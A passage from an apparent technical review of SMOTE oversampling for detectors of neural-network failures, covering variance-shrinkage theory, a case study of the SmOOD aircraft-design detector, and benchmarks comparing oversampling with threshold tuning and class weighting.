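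SMOTE points also tend to lie too close to the centre of the class. Elreedy and Atiya (2019), in *A Novel Distribution Analysis for SMOTE oversampling method in Handling Class Imbalance*, found that the points' average was nearly right but their spread was too small. They drew small samples from large datasets and compared the total variance of the synthetic points with that of the full data. On credit-card data, the synthetic points had 11% too little variance with three features and 28% too little with all 28 features. Increasing the number of examples from 50 to 500 reduced the shortfall only from 32% to 27%.

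The mismatch disappears as the number of failures n grows, if the number of neighbours K stays at five. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet, 2024) proves that the distribution of SMOTE points then converges to that of real failures. This happens because the points move closer to their seeds, with a typical distance proportional to (K/n)^(1/d), where d is the number of features. In the limit, SMOTE makes near-copies, r(x) goes to zero, and the procedure has the same effect as class weighting.

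How soon this happens depends heavily on d. With two features, (K/n)^(1/d) falls from 0.41 at 30 failures to 0.04 at 3,000. With ten features, it falls only from 0.84 to 0.53 over the same range. A detector with many features and few failures is therefore far from the limit.

Sakho and colleagues also prove that the density of SMOTE points falls to zero at the edge of the region where failures occur, even if real failures are common there. The proof assumes that this region is a ball with failures throughout it. No failures lie beyond the edge, so few of the lines SMOTE draws between failures pass close to it. The affected strip is very thin when K is five and failures are plentiful, but it widens as K grows. The failures that SMOTE underrepresents may include the most extreme ones, or those closest to the boundary with ID inputs.

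When SMOTE uses fewer neighbours, its synthetic points match the real distribution more closely but are less varied. *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) reports that, with small samples of air-pollution measurements, using one neighbour gave a closer match than using five. Elreedy and Atiya still recommend four to six, because points made with a single neighbour are almost copies of real ones and are less likely to help a classifier.

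### Data with many features

Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, calculate how much variance SMOTE removes when there are many features. In that setting, a failure's nearest neighbours are hardly closer than any other failure, so the seed and partner behave almost like two independent draws. If a synthetic point lies a random fraction λ of the way from seed to partner, each feature's variance is [(1 − λ)² + λ²] times its real variance. This factor averages 2/3 over λ between 0 and 1. The synthetic failures therefore have the same mean as the real ones but a third less variance, which is close to the largest shortfall in the credit-card data.

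This loss of variance can distort scores even through a feature that has nothing to do with failure. Suppose the detector in the worked example also receives a second feature that follows N(0,1) for both failures and ID inputs. Synthetic failures have only two thirds of the real failures' variance in this feature, but otherwise match them. Suppose also that two inputs should both get a risk of 50% after full balancing, but one has the average value of the irrelevant feature and the other is three standard deviations from it. A flexible detector would give the first a risk of about 55% and the second about 12%. At a threshold of 50%, it would flag only the first, although the two inputs are equally risky.

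A linear detector would not have this problem, because it cannot learn that both high and low values of a feature reduce the risk. Blagus and Lusa likewise find that SMOTE has little effect on classifiers that compare class averages but can harm those that estimate a separate variance for each class.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the closest training examples, can fail in the opposite direction. Synthetic failures lie further inwards than real examples, so on average they are closer to any new input. With many features, all distances become similar, and this small difference is enough to decide the vote. Blagus and Lusa simulated 80 training examples with purely random features. The rarer class had 36 of them, so balancing the classes required only eight synthetic examples. With 300 features, the nearest neighbour of practically every new input was synthetic.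 Such a detector would flag almost every input, so its discovery and false-alarm rates would both be near 100%.

When Blagus and Lusa used 1,000 features and 80 training examples, SMOTE made little difference for most other classifiers, which still assigned most inputs to the common class. Moving the threshold worked considerably better than SMOTE for random forests and support vector machines.

Xia and Klusowski compare SMOTE with random duplication by bounding how much worse a trained classifier can be than the best possible one on balanced data. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound for duplication is the same as for a balanced dataset with twice as many examples as there are real failures. With 30 failures, this is about 60 examples, although the training set would contain 3,940. The bound for SMOTE includes an extra term proportional to (k/N₁)^(1/d), where k is the number of neighbours,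 N₁ the number of real failures and d the number of features. This is the same quantity as the typical distance that Sakho and colleagues found. With ten features, halving the term requires 1,024 times as many failures.

Xia and Klusowski also ran simulations, because a larger upper bound doesn't prove that SMOTE performs worse. They used logistic regression on data from two normal distributions, with 10% of examples in the rare class. SMOTE had the larger excess error in almost every run, and for a fixed sample size the gap grew with the number of features.

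These results can be consistent with Chawla and colleagues' finding that SMOTE worked better than duplication for decision trees, because the bound for SMOTE does not cover trees. The bound assumes that a small change to an input changes the classifier's loss only slightly, but a tree's predictions can jump at the edges of its boxes. *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (Ahmad, Mousavi Kalan and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for kernel classifiers, which base each prediction on similarity to the training examples. According to Xia and Klusowski, this guarantee also requires real failures to be reasonably common around every point where failures can occur. Isolated failures in a small validation set may not meet that condition.

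### When added failures can improve the ranking

Rebalancing is equivalent to moving the threshold only if the detector can represent the true risks and has enough data to learn them. Many detectors can't represent the true risks, and for them rebalancing may change the order of the scores.

Suppose a detector can use only one of two yes-or-no warning signs. Sign A appears in 50% of failures and 0.2% of ID inputs. Sign B appears in 90% of failures and 5% of ID inputs. With a base rate of 1.5%, A produces 95 errors in 10,000 inputs (75 missed failures and 20 false alarms), while B produces 508 (15 missed failures and 493 false alarms). Training the detector to make the fewest errors will therefore select A. After full balancing, each missed failure counts as much as about 66 false alarms, and training will select B. Discovery rises from 50% to 90%, and the ROC-AUC rises from 0.749 to 0.925.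 Moving the original detector's threshold could not produce this improvement, because that detector can flag only inputs with sign A, all inputs, or none. Class weighting would also select B, so the improvement does not depend on synthetic data. A detector that could use both signs would not have to rely on just one.

When a detector copies the label of the single nearest training example, interpolation can change its decisions but weighting cannot. Duplicating a failure does not bring it closer to a new input, and the detector produces no probability for which the threshold could be lowered. Suppose there are failures at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and a sound input at (1, 0.6). A new input at (1, 0) is closest to the sound one, so the detector accepts it. If SMOTE places a synthetic failure at (1.1, 0), the detector flags it. This helps if the space between the two failures contains more failures,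 but otherwise it adds false alarms.

The simulations by Blagus and Lusa fit this account. With five features, SMOTE reduced nearest-neighbour classifiers' bias towards the common class and raised their overall accuracy when the classes really differed. With 1,000 features, SMOTE helped these classifiers only after Blagus and Lusa had selected 40 of the features, and it then also improved the ROC-AUC. The gains Intharah and colleagues found in their review of independent studies also shrink with stronger learners and tuned thresholds.

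Rebalancing can also make training steadier. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples, and at a base rate of 1.5%, about 38% of 64-example batches contain no failures. Class weighting then causes occasional very large adjustments, while a balanced training set puts around 32 failures in each batch. Both approaches are meant to produce the same final detector, but they may produce different ones if training stops early.

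There is also a statistical argument for rebalancing, because converting a low probability to the balanced scale magnifies small errors. At a base rate of 1.5%, an estimated risk of 1% converts to 40%, while a true risk of 2% converts to 57%, on the other side of the threshold. For models with a fixed number of parameters, Xia and Klusowski show that the error bound is proportional to 1/√(πN₁) when training on the original data and converting afterwards, and typically to 1/√N₁ when rebalancing. At the same base rate, 1/√(πN₁) is about eight times as large as 1/√N₁.

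This advantage may not appear in practice, since both expressions are upper bounds. According to standard statistical theory, if the detector is a logistic regression of the right form and there are enough examples, fitting it to the original data without weights gives the most precise estimates. Converting them to the balanced scale preserves that precision. Rebalancing is more likely to improve the ranking when the model is too simple for the problem or there are too few failures.

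Hassanat and colleagues accept that synthetic failures could help if they added information missing from the training sample, such as from a physical model or a separate data source. Wang's generic disturbances come close to meeting this condition because they were based on general knowledge of how the equipment breaks down. They helped the particle-physics classifier find fault types missing from training.

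## Case study: an aircraft-design detector trained on oversampled failures

An aircraft-design study from 2022 is a useful early example because readers can calculate both the discovery rate and the false-alarm rate from its published figures. Ben Braiek and colleagues, working with the aircraft maker Bombardier, trained their detector, SmOOD, on between 32 and 113 real failures and several times as many synthetic ones. SmOOD found most of the failures in a separate test set and raised few false alarms. But they published no result for the same detector without oversampling, so readers can't tell from the published figures alone how much the synthetic failures helped.

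### The simulator, the network and the labels

Aircraft designers use automated searches that propose thousands of designs and simulate each one. A search can take several days, so Ben Braiek and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the simulator's results much faster. Each network predicts one quantity: the maximum take-off weight, the time to climb to cruising altitude, or the balanced field length, which is the shortest runway that leaves room either to take off or to stop if an engine fails. If the detector, SmOOD, flags a design, the system runs the simulator instead of using the network's prediction.

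Fifteen variables, including wing shape, engine thrust and the mass of various parts, describe each design. The engineers chose designs by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of every variable into equal steps and combines them so that the designs cover the whole space. They had 2,259 designs for training and 1,960 for testing.

To label failures, Ben Braiek and colleagues repeatedly resampled the validation errors and calculated a 99% confidence interval for the typical error. They labelled a design OOD if its error exceeded the interval's upper limit. This limit was 5.2% of the full range for take-off weight, 8.7% for climb time and 6.4% for field length.

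By this rule, 1.59%, 5.0% and 1.42% of the validation designs were failures. These percentages match 36, 113 and 32 of the 2,259 training designs, so the engineers probably used cross-validation to validate on every training design. They would have split the data into parts and checked each part with a network trained on the others. The labels would then have come from several slightly different networks, although the detector was meant to find the failures of one final network.

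### Four measures of an erratic prediction

SmOOD's classifier does not use the 15 design variables directly. It uses four numbers, called a sensitivity profile, that describe how the network's prediction changes around a design. The simulator's results mostly change smoothly from one design to the next, so Ben Braiek and colleagues treat erratic changes in the prediction as a warning sign. They add small random changes Δx to the design x, drawn uniformly between −δ and δ, and calculate:

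- SA(x) = average of |f(x + Δx) − f(x)|
- SV(x) = variance of |f(x + Δx) − f(x)|
- JA(x) = ‖average of J(x + Δx)‖
- JV(x) = ‖variance of J(x + Δx)‖

Here f is the network's prediction, and J is its Jacobian, a list of 15 slopes, one for each design variable. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. The published formula for JV subtracts the average slope from the changed design instead of from the slope at that design, which is presumably a misprint.

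Suppose there is one design variable and δ is 0.1. If the prediction is a straight line with a slope of 2, SA is 0.1, JA is 2 and JV is 0. If the design is instead at the bottom of a V whose sides have slopes of −2 and 2, SA and SV are the same as before, but JA is 0 and JV is 4. The networks consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, so their slopes can change suddenly. Averaging over nearby designs is therefore more reliable than using the slope at one point.

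In the validation data, all four measures differed between failures and ID designs, with p-values below one in a million. The uncertainty estimates of the older Gaussian processes did not differ significantly between the two groups. The small p-values show that the profile carried information about failures before any oversampling, but not how well a classifier can separate the groups.

The profile will not reveal every failure, because a network can be wrong while its predictions change smoothly. Abrupt changes in the predictions can also reflect real differences between designs. Ben Braiek and colleagues note that two nearly identical designs can have very different climb times, since some designs fail to take off.

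### Choosing the classifier and the oversampling method

Ben Braiek and colleagues tried four classifiers (logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and gradient boosting) and four oversampling methods (SMOTE, Borderline-SMOTE, ADASYN and SVM-SMOTE). They chose gradient boosting and SVM-SMOTE using five-fold cross-validation. Gradient boosting adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. SVM-SMOTE creates synthetic failures near the boundary between the classes. They do not report scores for the 16 possible pairs.

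They then tuned the number of neighbours that SVM-SMOTE uses (5, 10 or 15) and the oversampling ratio (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1), but did not report which values worked best. For field length, these ratios produce 16 to 69 synthetic failures for each of the 32 real ones. With 15 neighbours, each seed failure can pair with almost half of the other real failures, so some synthetic points may lie far from any real one.

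SVM-SMOTE creates new sensitivity profiles, not new designs. A profile does not identify a particular aircraft, so engineers cannot check a synthetic failure by running it through the simulator.

SVM-SMOTE may have suited these data. When Ben Braiek and colleagues plotted the profiles in two dimensions, the ID designs formed a cluster and the failures lay scattered far from its centre. Outlying failures may have few ID neighbours, in which case SVM-SMOTE places new points further out instead of between known failures. But SVM-SMOTE may also have been chosen partly by chance. Together with six learning rates and three numbers of trees, the settings allow 216 combinations, and each validation fold held only six or seven field-length failures, so finding one more would raise the fold's discovery rate by about 15 percentage points.

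It is also unclear whether Ben Braiek and colleagues oversampled before splitting the data into folds. They describe oversampling before cross-validation, but do not say whether they kept synthetic failures out of the validation folds. If they oversampled first, a validation fold could contain synthetic failures made from real ones in the training folds, which would be unusually easy for the detector to recognise. At full balance, almost 99% of the field-length failures in each validation fold would be synthetic. This could have led them to choose the wrong method or too high a ratio. It would not have inflated the final test results, because the counts below match a test set with no synthetic failures.

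### Failures found and false alarms

Ben Braiek and colleagues report precision and discovery, but not the false-alarm rate. Solving the earlier precision formula for F, with precision written as P, gives

F = πD(1 − P) / (P(1 − π))

For take-off weight, 1.17% of the 1,960 test designs were failures, which is 23 designs. A discovery rate of 91% means that SmOOD found 21 of them. With a precision of 72%, it must have flagged 29 designs in total, so eight were false alarms among 1,937 ID designs, or 0.4%. The same calculation for all three quantities gives:

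| | Take-off weight | Climb time | Field length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the test set | 23 | 103 | 22 |
| Failures found | 21 | 96 | 16 |
| Discovery rate | 91% | 93% | 73% |
| 95% interval for discovery | 73–98% | 87–97% | 52–87% |
| Precision | 72% | 70% | 76% |
| False alarms | 8 | about 41 | 5 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0.3% |

The running times support these counts. The simulator took just under three hours for the whole test set, or about 5.4 seconds per design. Dividing the combined system's running times by 5.4 seconds gives 29, 138 and 21 simulations, almost exactly the numbers of flagged designs implied by precision and discovery.

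The intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, account only for the small number of test failures, not for the variation from retraining the network or detector. Even so, take-off weight and field length could have the same true discovery rate, although their published figures differ by 18 percentage points.

For comparison, Ben Braiek and colleagues tested a simpler rule on the Gaussian processes. It compares each prediction with the known results for similar designs and flags the design if the differences vary too much. This rule found 10% of the failures for take-off weight and field length, and 2% for climb time, with a precision of 11% to 14%. For climb time, flagging designs at random would have given a higher precision, about 41%, because the Gaussian process failed on that share of designs.

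The comparison is not a fair test of the two detectors, so SmOOD's large advantage cannot be credited to oversampling. The engineers set the simpler rule's threshold so that about 95% of validation designs passed. The rule could then have found only about one in eight of the climb-time failures, even if every design it flagged had been a failure. The rule also used a different prediction model and did not learn from labelled failures.

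### Smaller errors and faster results

Using the simulator for flagged designs reduced the root mean square error on the test set, a measure that gives large errors extra weight, by 47% for take-off weight, 45% for climb time and 12% for field length. For take-off weight, simulating 1.5% of the designs removed 72% of the total squared error. For field length, SmOOD found 16 of the 22 failures but removed only 23% of the squared error.

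SmOOD probably missed some of the worst failures. The 99% confidence interval for the field-length test error ran from 0.0124 to 0.0599, a width that suggests a few designs accounted for most of the squared error. If SmOOD had found all of these designs, the remaining error should have been close to the lower end of the interval, but it was 0.0317. The discovery rate doesn't show how severe the missed failures were, because it counts every failure equally.

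The combined system was 68 times as fast as the simulator for take-off weight and 14 times as fast for climb time. The published table also gives 14 for field length, but its running times (nearly three hours for the simulator and 1 minute 54 seconds for the combined system) give about 94. The average speed-up of 58 that Ben Braiek and colleagues report also fits only the higher figure, so the 14 for field length is probably a copying error.

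The networks and the detector run so quickly that the speed-up is almost exactly the total number of designs divided by the number flagged. A perfect detector would have flagged only the 22 field-length failures, for a speed-up of 89. SmOOD's speed-up was higher, at 94, only because it had more missed failures than false alarms and so flagged fewer than 22 designs.

Each false alarm took only 5.4 seconds of computing, so flagging another 5% of the designs would add about nine minutes. The harm from missed failures is harder to measure, but the two senior Bombardier engineers whom Ben Braiek and colleagues interviewed considered it serious. They pointed out that the automated search passes a single best design on to managers and other teams, and that a design based on unreliable predictions could be inefficient without anyone noticing for some time. If they are right, it would be worth accepting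 many more false alarms to find a few more failures.

### How much could oversampling have contributed?

Ben Braiek and colleagues call oversampling a "necessary means" of making the classifier more sensitive to failures. Training the detector took 0.43 seconds, so they could easily have tested this by training the same classifier on the original data and comparing it with SmOOD at the same false-alarm rate. A version with class weighting instead of oversampling would also have shown whether the synthetic profiles added anything.

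The model with two normal distributions from the theory section gives a rough idea of what they might have found. Suppose that each detector's scores follow this model and that oversampling only lowered the effective threshold. The published discovery and false-alarm rates then determine how well the scores separate the two classes, and the validation base rate determines which designs the detector would have flagged at a threshold of 0.5 without oversampling:

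| | With oversampling (published results) | Without oversampling (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 21 failures found, 8 false alarms | 19 found, 2 false alarms |
| Climb time | 96 found, about 41 false alarms | 84 found, 9 false alarms |
| Field length | 16 found, 5 false alarms | 15 found, 3 false alarms |

On these assumptions, the detector would have found most of the failures without oversampling, because the sensitivity profile separates the classes well. Oversampling would have found about 15 more failures across the three quantities and raised about 40 more false alarms. The real difference could be larger or smaller, because gradient boosting scores may not follow normal distributions and the synthetic profiles may also have changed how the detector ranked the designs.

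Ben Braiek and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 because it balanced precision and discovery well and they feared that tuning it would overfit the validation data. That concern is reasonable, since two of the quantities had only 32 or 36 failures. But the oversampling ratio also affects which designs a threshold of 0.5 flags, so by choosing the ratio on the validation data, they in effect tuned the threshold on those data too. They also judged the balance from precision-recall curves for the test set, so the decision to keep 0.5 was not entirely independent of the test data.

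The engineers could also have simulated more designs to obtain real failures. At 5.4 seconds per design, simulating another 2,259 would have taken about three and a half hours and roughly doubled the number of known failures. Tuning the neural networks took longer, between 5.7 and 22.8 hours for each quantity. New simulations would have provided correct labels and failures that did not lie on lines through the old ones, but the larger dataset would have required another round of cross-validation.

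### A test of large errors, with little shift

The training and test designs appear to come from the same sampling plan. Failures made up similar shares of the validation and test data: 1.59% and 1.17% for take-off weight, 5.0% and 5.26% for climb time, and 1.42% and 1.12% for field length. SmOOD therefore had to find designs with large errors among aircraft similar to those in the training data. Ben Braiek and colleagues describe the failures as extreme cases with differing patterns "rather than representing a novel distribution". Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope detection.

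The results do not show how SmOOD would perform on, say, aircraft with much larger wings than any in the training data. They also may not describe its performance in a real design search, because Ben Braiek and colleagues measured errors and running times on the fixed test set. A search favours designs with the best predicted performance, and some of these look good only because the network is wrong about them. If failures made up 20% of the designs in a search, and SmOOD kept its discovery and false-alarm rates for take-off weight, it would flag about 19% of all the designs, and the speed-up would fall from 68 to about 5.

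A more recent study found an extreme version of this problem. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, used a neural network to replace part of a simulation of a collapsing star. The network's outputs became its inputs at the next step, so small errors accumulated and carried the simulation far from the training data. A detector based on distance from those data kept the simulation from crashing, but it sent about 97% of the calculations back to the original solver. Including the detector's running time, the simulation was slightly slower than with the original solver alone.

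Thümmler and Kuroda also derive the share of flagged inputs at which such a system stops saving time:

d = (1 − g − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the network's running time and g is the detector's, both as fractions of the solver's. In the star simulation, r was 0.17 and g was 0.391, so the system saved time only if it flagged fewer than 53% of inputs. In the aircraft study, both were close to zero, so the break-even point was close to 100%, but the saving would still be tiny if the detector flagged nearly every design. A better network barely helped in the star simulation. One that lasted four times as long without a detector still had 98.1% of its calculations sent back to the solver, compared with 99.7% for the weaker network.

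The same arithmetic applies to *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026), which describes a network that predicts physical systems and sends doubtful cases to a conventional solver. The paper reports 25-fold and 70-fold speed-ups in two simulated environments. These figures must be for the network alone, because in one setting the system sends a quarter of cases to the solver, which limits the overall speed-up to fourfold if every case takes the solver the same time.

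In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2025) provide data that could support a stronger test of a detector like SmOOD. Their benchmark covers hot rolling, sheet-metal forming, electric motors and heatsinks, and includes designs and operating conditions outside the networks' training range. They used it to study adapting networks to new conditions, not detecting failures, but an engineer could label the large errors and test a detector on them.

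### Later work at Bombardier

Ben Braiek and colleagues planned to save the designs that SmOOD flagged and use them to retrain the network. This would provide real new examples, since the simulator calculates the correct result for every flagged design. In the take-off weight test, it would have added 21 confirmed failures to the original 36. But the system never simulates the failures that SmOOD misses, so the new examples would mostly be of kinds SmOOD could already detect. Retraining would also change which designs the network gets wrong, so the engineers would have to label the failures again.

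Ali Tfaily, a Bombardier engineer and co-author of the SmOOD study, has since worked on related problems but not on SmOOD itself. In *Bayesian optimization with hidden constraints for aircraft design* (2024), Tfaily, Diouane and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which designs would crash the simulator. One of their simulators crashes when a design has too little engine thrust at the start of the cruise. The classifier steers the search away from designs likely to crash the simulator, so a false alarm can lead the search to miss a good design.

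On a test function whose best point lay in a small safe area surrounded by failures, a search that relied fully on the classifier had not reached that point after 50 evaluations. Reducing the classifier's influence allowed the search to find it, and also led to better designs in a landing-gear problem. A false alarm in SmOOD adds a few seconds of simulation, but in this system it could make the search miss the best design. An oversampling ratio that works well for SmOOD could therefore be too high for this system.

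In *Transfer learning in Bayesian optimization for aircraft design*, Tfaily, Diouane and colleagues (2026) use Gaussian processes and describe neural networks as "not ideal" for problems with fewer than 100 design variables and relatively little data. This is consistent with the SmOOD result, because the networks in that study were trained on 2,259 simulations, while these optimization searches begin with far fewer. Neither of the later papers cites SmOOD or tests its detector without oversampling.

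## Benchmarks and clinical data: better detection or a moved threshold

The published SmOOD results don't show whether the synthetic failures improved the detector's ranking or only lowered its effective threshold. A better ranking lets the detector find more failures at the same false-alarm rate, while a lower threshold finds more only by adding the same false alarms as lowering it by hand. Other researchers have made this comparison on large collections of tabular data. The rare class there is usually something like a disease or a software defect rather than a model's failure, but the detector's task is similar.

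### Evidence for a better ranking

The largest comparison of oversampling methods found that they improve average performance. Kovács (2019), in *An empirical comparison and evaluation of minority oversampling techniques*, tested 85 methods on 104 datasets with four learners: nearest neighbours, a support vector machine (SVM), a decision tree and a small neural network. Averaged over the datasets, SMOTE scored higher than no oversampling for every learner and on every measure. Mean ROC-AUC rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for the SVM and from 0.812 to 0.881 for the decision tree.

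Methods more elaborate than SMOTE added little. For each learner, the best of the 85 methods exceeded SMOTE's mean ROC-AUC by only 0.003 to 0.009. The *Ranking* page in the documentation for smote-variants, the software Kovács released, lists a mean ROC-AUC of 0.903 for the top method overall and 0.904 for the second.

A constant shift in the scores leaves ROC-AUC unchanged, so it cannot explain a gain of 0.043 or 0.069. But Intharah and colleagues point out that the benchmark left out the most relevant comparisons, which are strong ensembles (such as random forests or gradient boosting), class weighting and a tuned threshold. It also compared averages without counting how often SMOTE improved the results. If SMOTE raised ROC-AUC by 0.10 on 50 datasets and lowered it by 0.01 on the other 54, for example, the mean would rise by 0.043, the same as the SVM's gain, even though SMOTE made the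 ranking worse on most datasets.

The way Kovács chose each method's settings may also have favoured oversampling. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) report in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* that Kovács used the settings that gave the best results on the test data. This gives an oversampling method with several settings more chances to do well by luck than training without oversampling. Intharah and colleagues found that 35 of 71 studies also used the evaluation data to choose the proposed method's settings or the amount of resampling.

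Elor and Averbuch-Elor compared four SMOTE-type methods with no balancing, using 73 datasets and seven learners. When they chose settings on the test data, all four methods improved the ranking of examples considerably. When they chose settings on separate validation data, the gains remained for a neural network, an SVM, a decision tree, AdaBoost (an early boosting method) and LightGBM, but disappeared for XGBoost and CatBoost. LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost are all libraries for gradient boosting, the kind of classifier SmOOD uses, so an engineer can't predict whether oversampling will help a detector just from knowing that it uses gradient boosting.

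CatBoost without balancing had the highest mean ROC-AUC of all the combinations. When Elor and Averbuch-Elor averaged ranks across datasets instead, CatBoost with SVM-SMOTE, which is close to SmOOD's own combination, came first. The difference between the two is too small to count as evidence that SmOOD needed its synthetic failures.

### How G-mean and F1 reward a lower threshold

Papers on oversampling often report G-mean or F1 instead of a ranking measure. Both describe the detector at one threshold. With discovery rate D, false-alarm rate F and precision P, they are

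G-mean = √(D(1 − F))

F1 = 2PD / (P + D)

The two-normal example from the theory section shows how both measures respond when oversampling does nothing except move the threshold. Failures make up 1.5% of inputs, and the ranking is identical in every row:

| Oversampling ratio | Discovery rate | False-alarm rate | G-mean | F1 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 (no rebalancing) | 14% | 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
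| 0.07 | 37% | 1.0% | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 62% | 4.5% | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| 1 (full balance) | 84% | 15.9% | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

G-mean more than doubles because discovery starts so low that a large improvement outweighs the extra false alarms. Intharah and colleagues note that when the two classes have normally distributed scores with equal variance, G-mean is highest with the cut-off midway between the two average scores. Full balancing puts the cut-off there, so in this case it gives the best possible G-mean without improving the detector.

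F1 also rises at first, but it peaks near a ratio of 0.07 and then falls below its starting value because precision drops sharply. The same detector can therefore appear to do best with a little oversampling in a study that reports F1, and with full balance in one that reports G-mean. G-mean also does not depend on the base rate, so if failures became ten times rarer, the detector would keep the same G-mean but lose most of its remaining precision.

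A published "AUC" can also rise when only the threshold has moved. Intharah and colleagues found two studies that gave this name to (1 + D − F)/2, the average accuracy on the two classes at a single threshold. In the example, this number rises from 0.57 to 0.84 while the true ROC-AUC stays at 0.92. The SVM that Elor and Averbuch-Elor used returned only class labels, so its gain in ROC-AUC may partly come from a moved threshold.

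### Results with strong learners and tuned thresholds

In November 2026, Intharah and colleagues published a benchmark that includes the comparisons Kovács left out. They tested six learners, ranging from a single decision tree to a random forest and gradient boosting, on 110 two-class datasets, and applied every oversampling method to the training data only. SMOTE could run on 106 of the datasets, though only partly on one, which gives 636 combinations of dataset and learner.

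Whether SMOTE helped depended almost entirely on the measure. It beat no resampling in 83.5% of the combinations by G-mean, with a median gain of 0.056, and in 61.8% by F1. It won in 49.7% by ROC-AUC, with a median difference of zero, and in only 34.3% by PR-AUC. Moving the threshold would produce a similar pattern, except that it would leave PR-AUC unchanged too. PR-AUC depends heavily on the inputs with the highest scores, so SMOTE seems to have made the ranking of those inputs slightly worse more often than better.

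Intharah and colleagues also trained the learners on the original data and chose the threshold with the best cross-validated G-mean on the training set. The tuned threshold beat SMOTE's G-mean by a median of 0.039 for the random forest and 0.040 for gradient boosting, while SMOTE beat the untuned threshold by 0.046 and 0.042. With these two learners, then, SMOTE moved the threshold roughly half as far as needed to maximise G-mean. The comparison slightly favours the tuned threshold, because Intharah and colleagues tuned it for the measure they reported and left SMOTE's at 0.5. Even so, it shows that tuning the threshold can achieve SMOTE's gain in G-mean without synthetic data. Class weighting gave about the same results as SMOTE on all four measures they tested.

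Averages and medians can hide real gains on particular datasets. In a second run on 42 tasks, Intharah and colleagues grouped datasets from the same original source. With gradient boosting, SMOTE raised PR-AUC by more than 0.01 compared with no resampling in 10 of the 30 groups, and lowered it by more than 0.01 in five. An engineer with enough failures to test a detector with and without SMOTE may therefore find that it helps, but the benchmark gives little reason to expect this.

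Elor and Averbuch-Elor reached a similar conclusion with F1. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, balancing improved F1 for every learner, and simple duplication did about as well as the SMOTE-type methods. When they tuned the threshold, balancing helped only the neural network and the SVM, and the SVM had no threshold to tune. Sakho and colleagues argue that the same results show oversampling still improved F1 for LightGBM and XGBoost after tuning, and they object that one of the main comparisons tuned the threshold only for the models without rebalancing. But in their own experiments, on 13 datasets with ten rebalancing strategies, training without rebalancing was also competitive on most datasets. One of their modified versions of SMOTE became promising only when they made the rare class even rarer.

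Tabular foundation models, the newest kind of tabular model, seem to benefit least from oversampling. They learn from millions of synthetic datasets, then predict the labels of a new table directly from its training rows, without further training. Intharah and colleagues ran one such model, TabPFN-3.5, on 38 tasks. SMOTE lowered its ROC-AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032, possibly because the model treats the rows it receives as a sample of the real population, and interpolated rows are a poor sample. Without resampling, TabPFN-3.5 ranked examples better than the random forest or gradient boosting did with or without SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues also cite McDowell and colleagues (2026), who tried several corrections on an earlier version of the model and found that moving the threshold worked best on two-class tasks.

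### Ranking at low false-alarm rates

In one benchmark, oversampling had a clear advantage at the low false-alarm rates that matter most for many detectors. ROC-AUC covers every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, although few users would tolerate a detector that flags a tenth of all normal inputs. In *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification*, Haluška, Brabec and Komárek (2023) therefore also measured the area under the curve only up to a false-alarm rate equal to the ratio of rare to common examples. With one rare example for every 100 common ones, that limit is 1%.

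They compared 16 methods with no preprocessing on 23 datasets, six of them from cybersecurity, and let an automated system search for the best classifier each time. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best:

| Method | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC | Partial ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preprocessing | 6.2 | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| Random duplication | 9.2 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| SMOTE | 6.3 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| SVM-SMOTE | 4.8 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
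| Random undersampling | 10.3 | 9.8 | 5.8 |

SMOTE and no preprocessing had about the same PR-AUC but very different partial areas. SVM-SMOTE, the method used in SmOOD, did best on all three measures among the methods that finished on nearly every dataset. Its mean PR-AUC was 0.012 higher than SMOTE's, but the differences among SMOTE and three of its variants were not statistically significant.

The partial-area result is hard to interpret. Random undersampling, which discards most of the common examples, ranked near the bottom on PR-AUC but well above no preprocessing on the partial area. Both measures concentrate on the highest-scoring inputs, so they should mostly agree. Methods that equalise the classes generally did well on the partial area, while those that delete only a few common examples near the boundary ranked about as low as no preprocessing. Either balancing improved the very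 top of the ranking in a way that PR-AUC didn't capture, or the partial-area calculation depended on the scale of the scores and so partly reflected a moved threshold. Average ranks can't distinguish these explanations or show how large the gains were.

The results varied by dataset too. On EMBER, a collection of malware files described by 300 features, undersampling did best and SMOTE came twelfth. Haluška and colleagues suggest that nearest-neighbour distances become less useful with so many features.

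### What oversampling does to predicted risks

The evidence on calibration is more consistent than the evidence on ranking. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) simulated 24 medical scenarios with logistic regression. It compared no correction with random undersampling, duplication and SMOTE, and tested every model on 100,000 new cases. The corrections never raised the median ROC-AUC above that of the uncorrected models.

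Balancing the classes inflated the predicted risks by almost exactly the expected amount. Full balancing should add log((1 − π)/π) to the log-odds, which is 4.6 when the base rate π is 1%, 2.2 at 10% and 0.8 at 30%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues estimated how much to add to each model's log-odds to make its average predicted risk correct. For the balanced models, the medians were −4.5 or lower at a base rate of 1%, −2.1 or lower at 10% and −0.7 or lower at 30%. For the uncorrected models, they were all close to zero.

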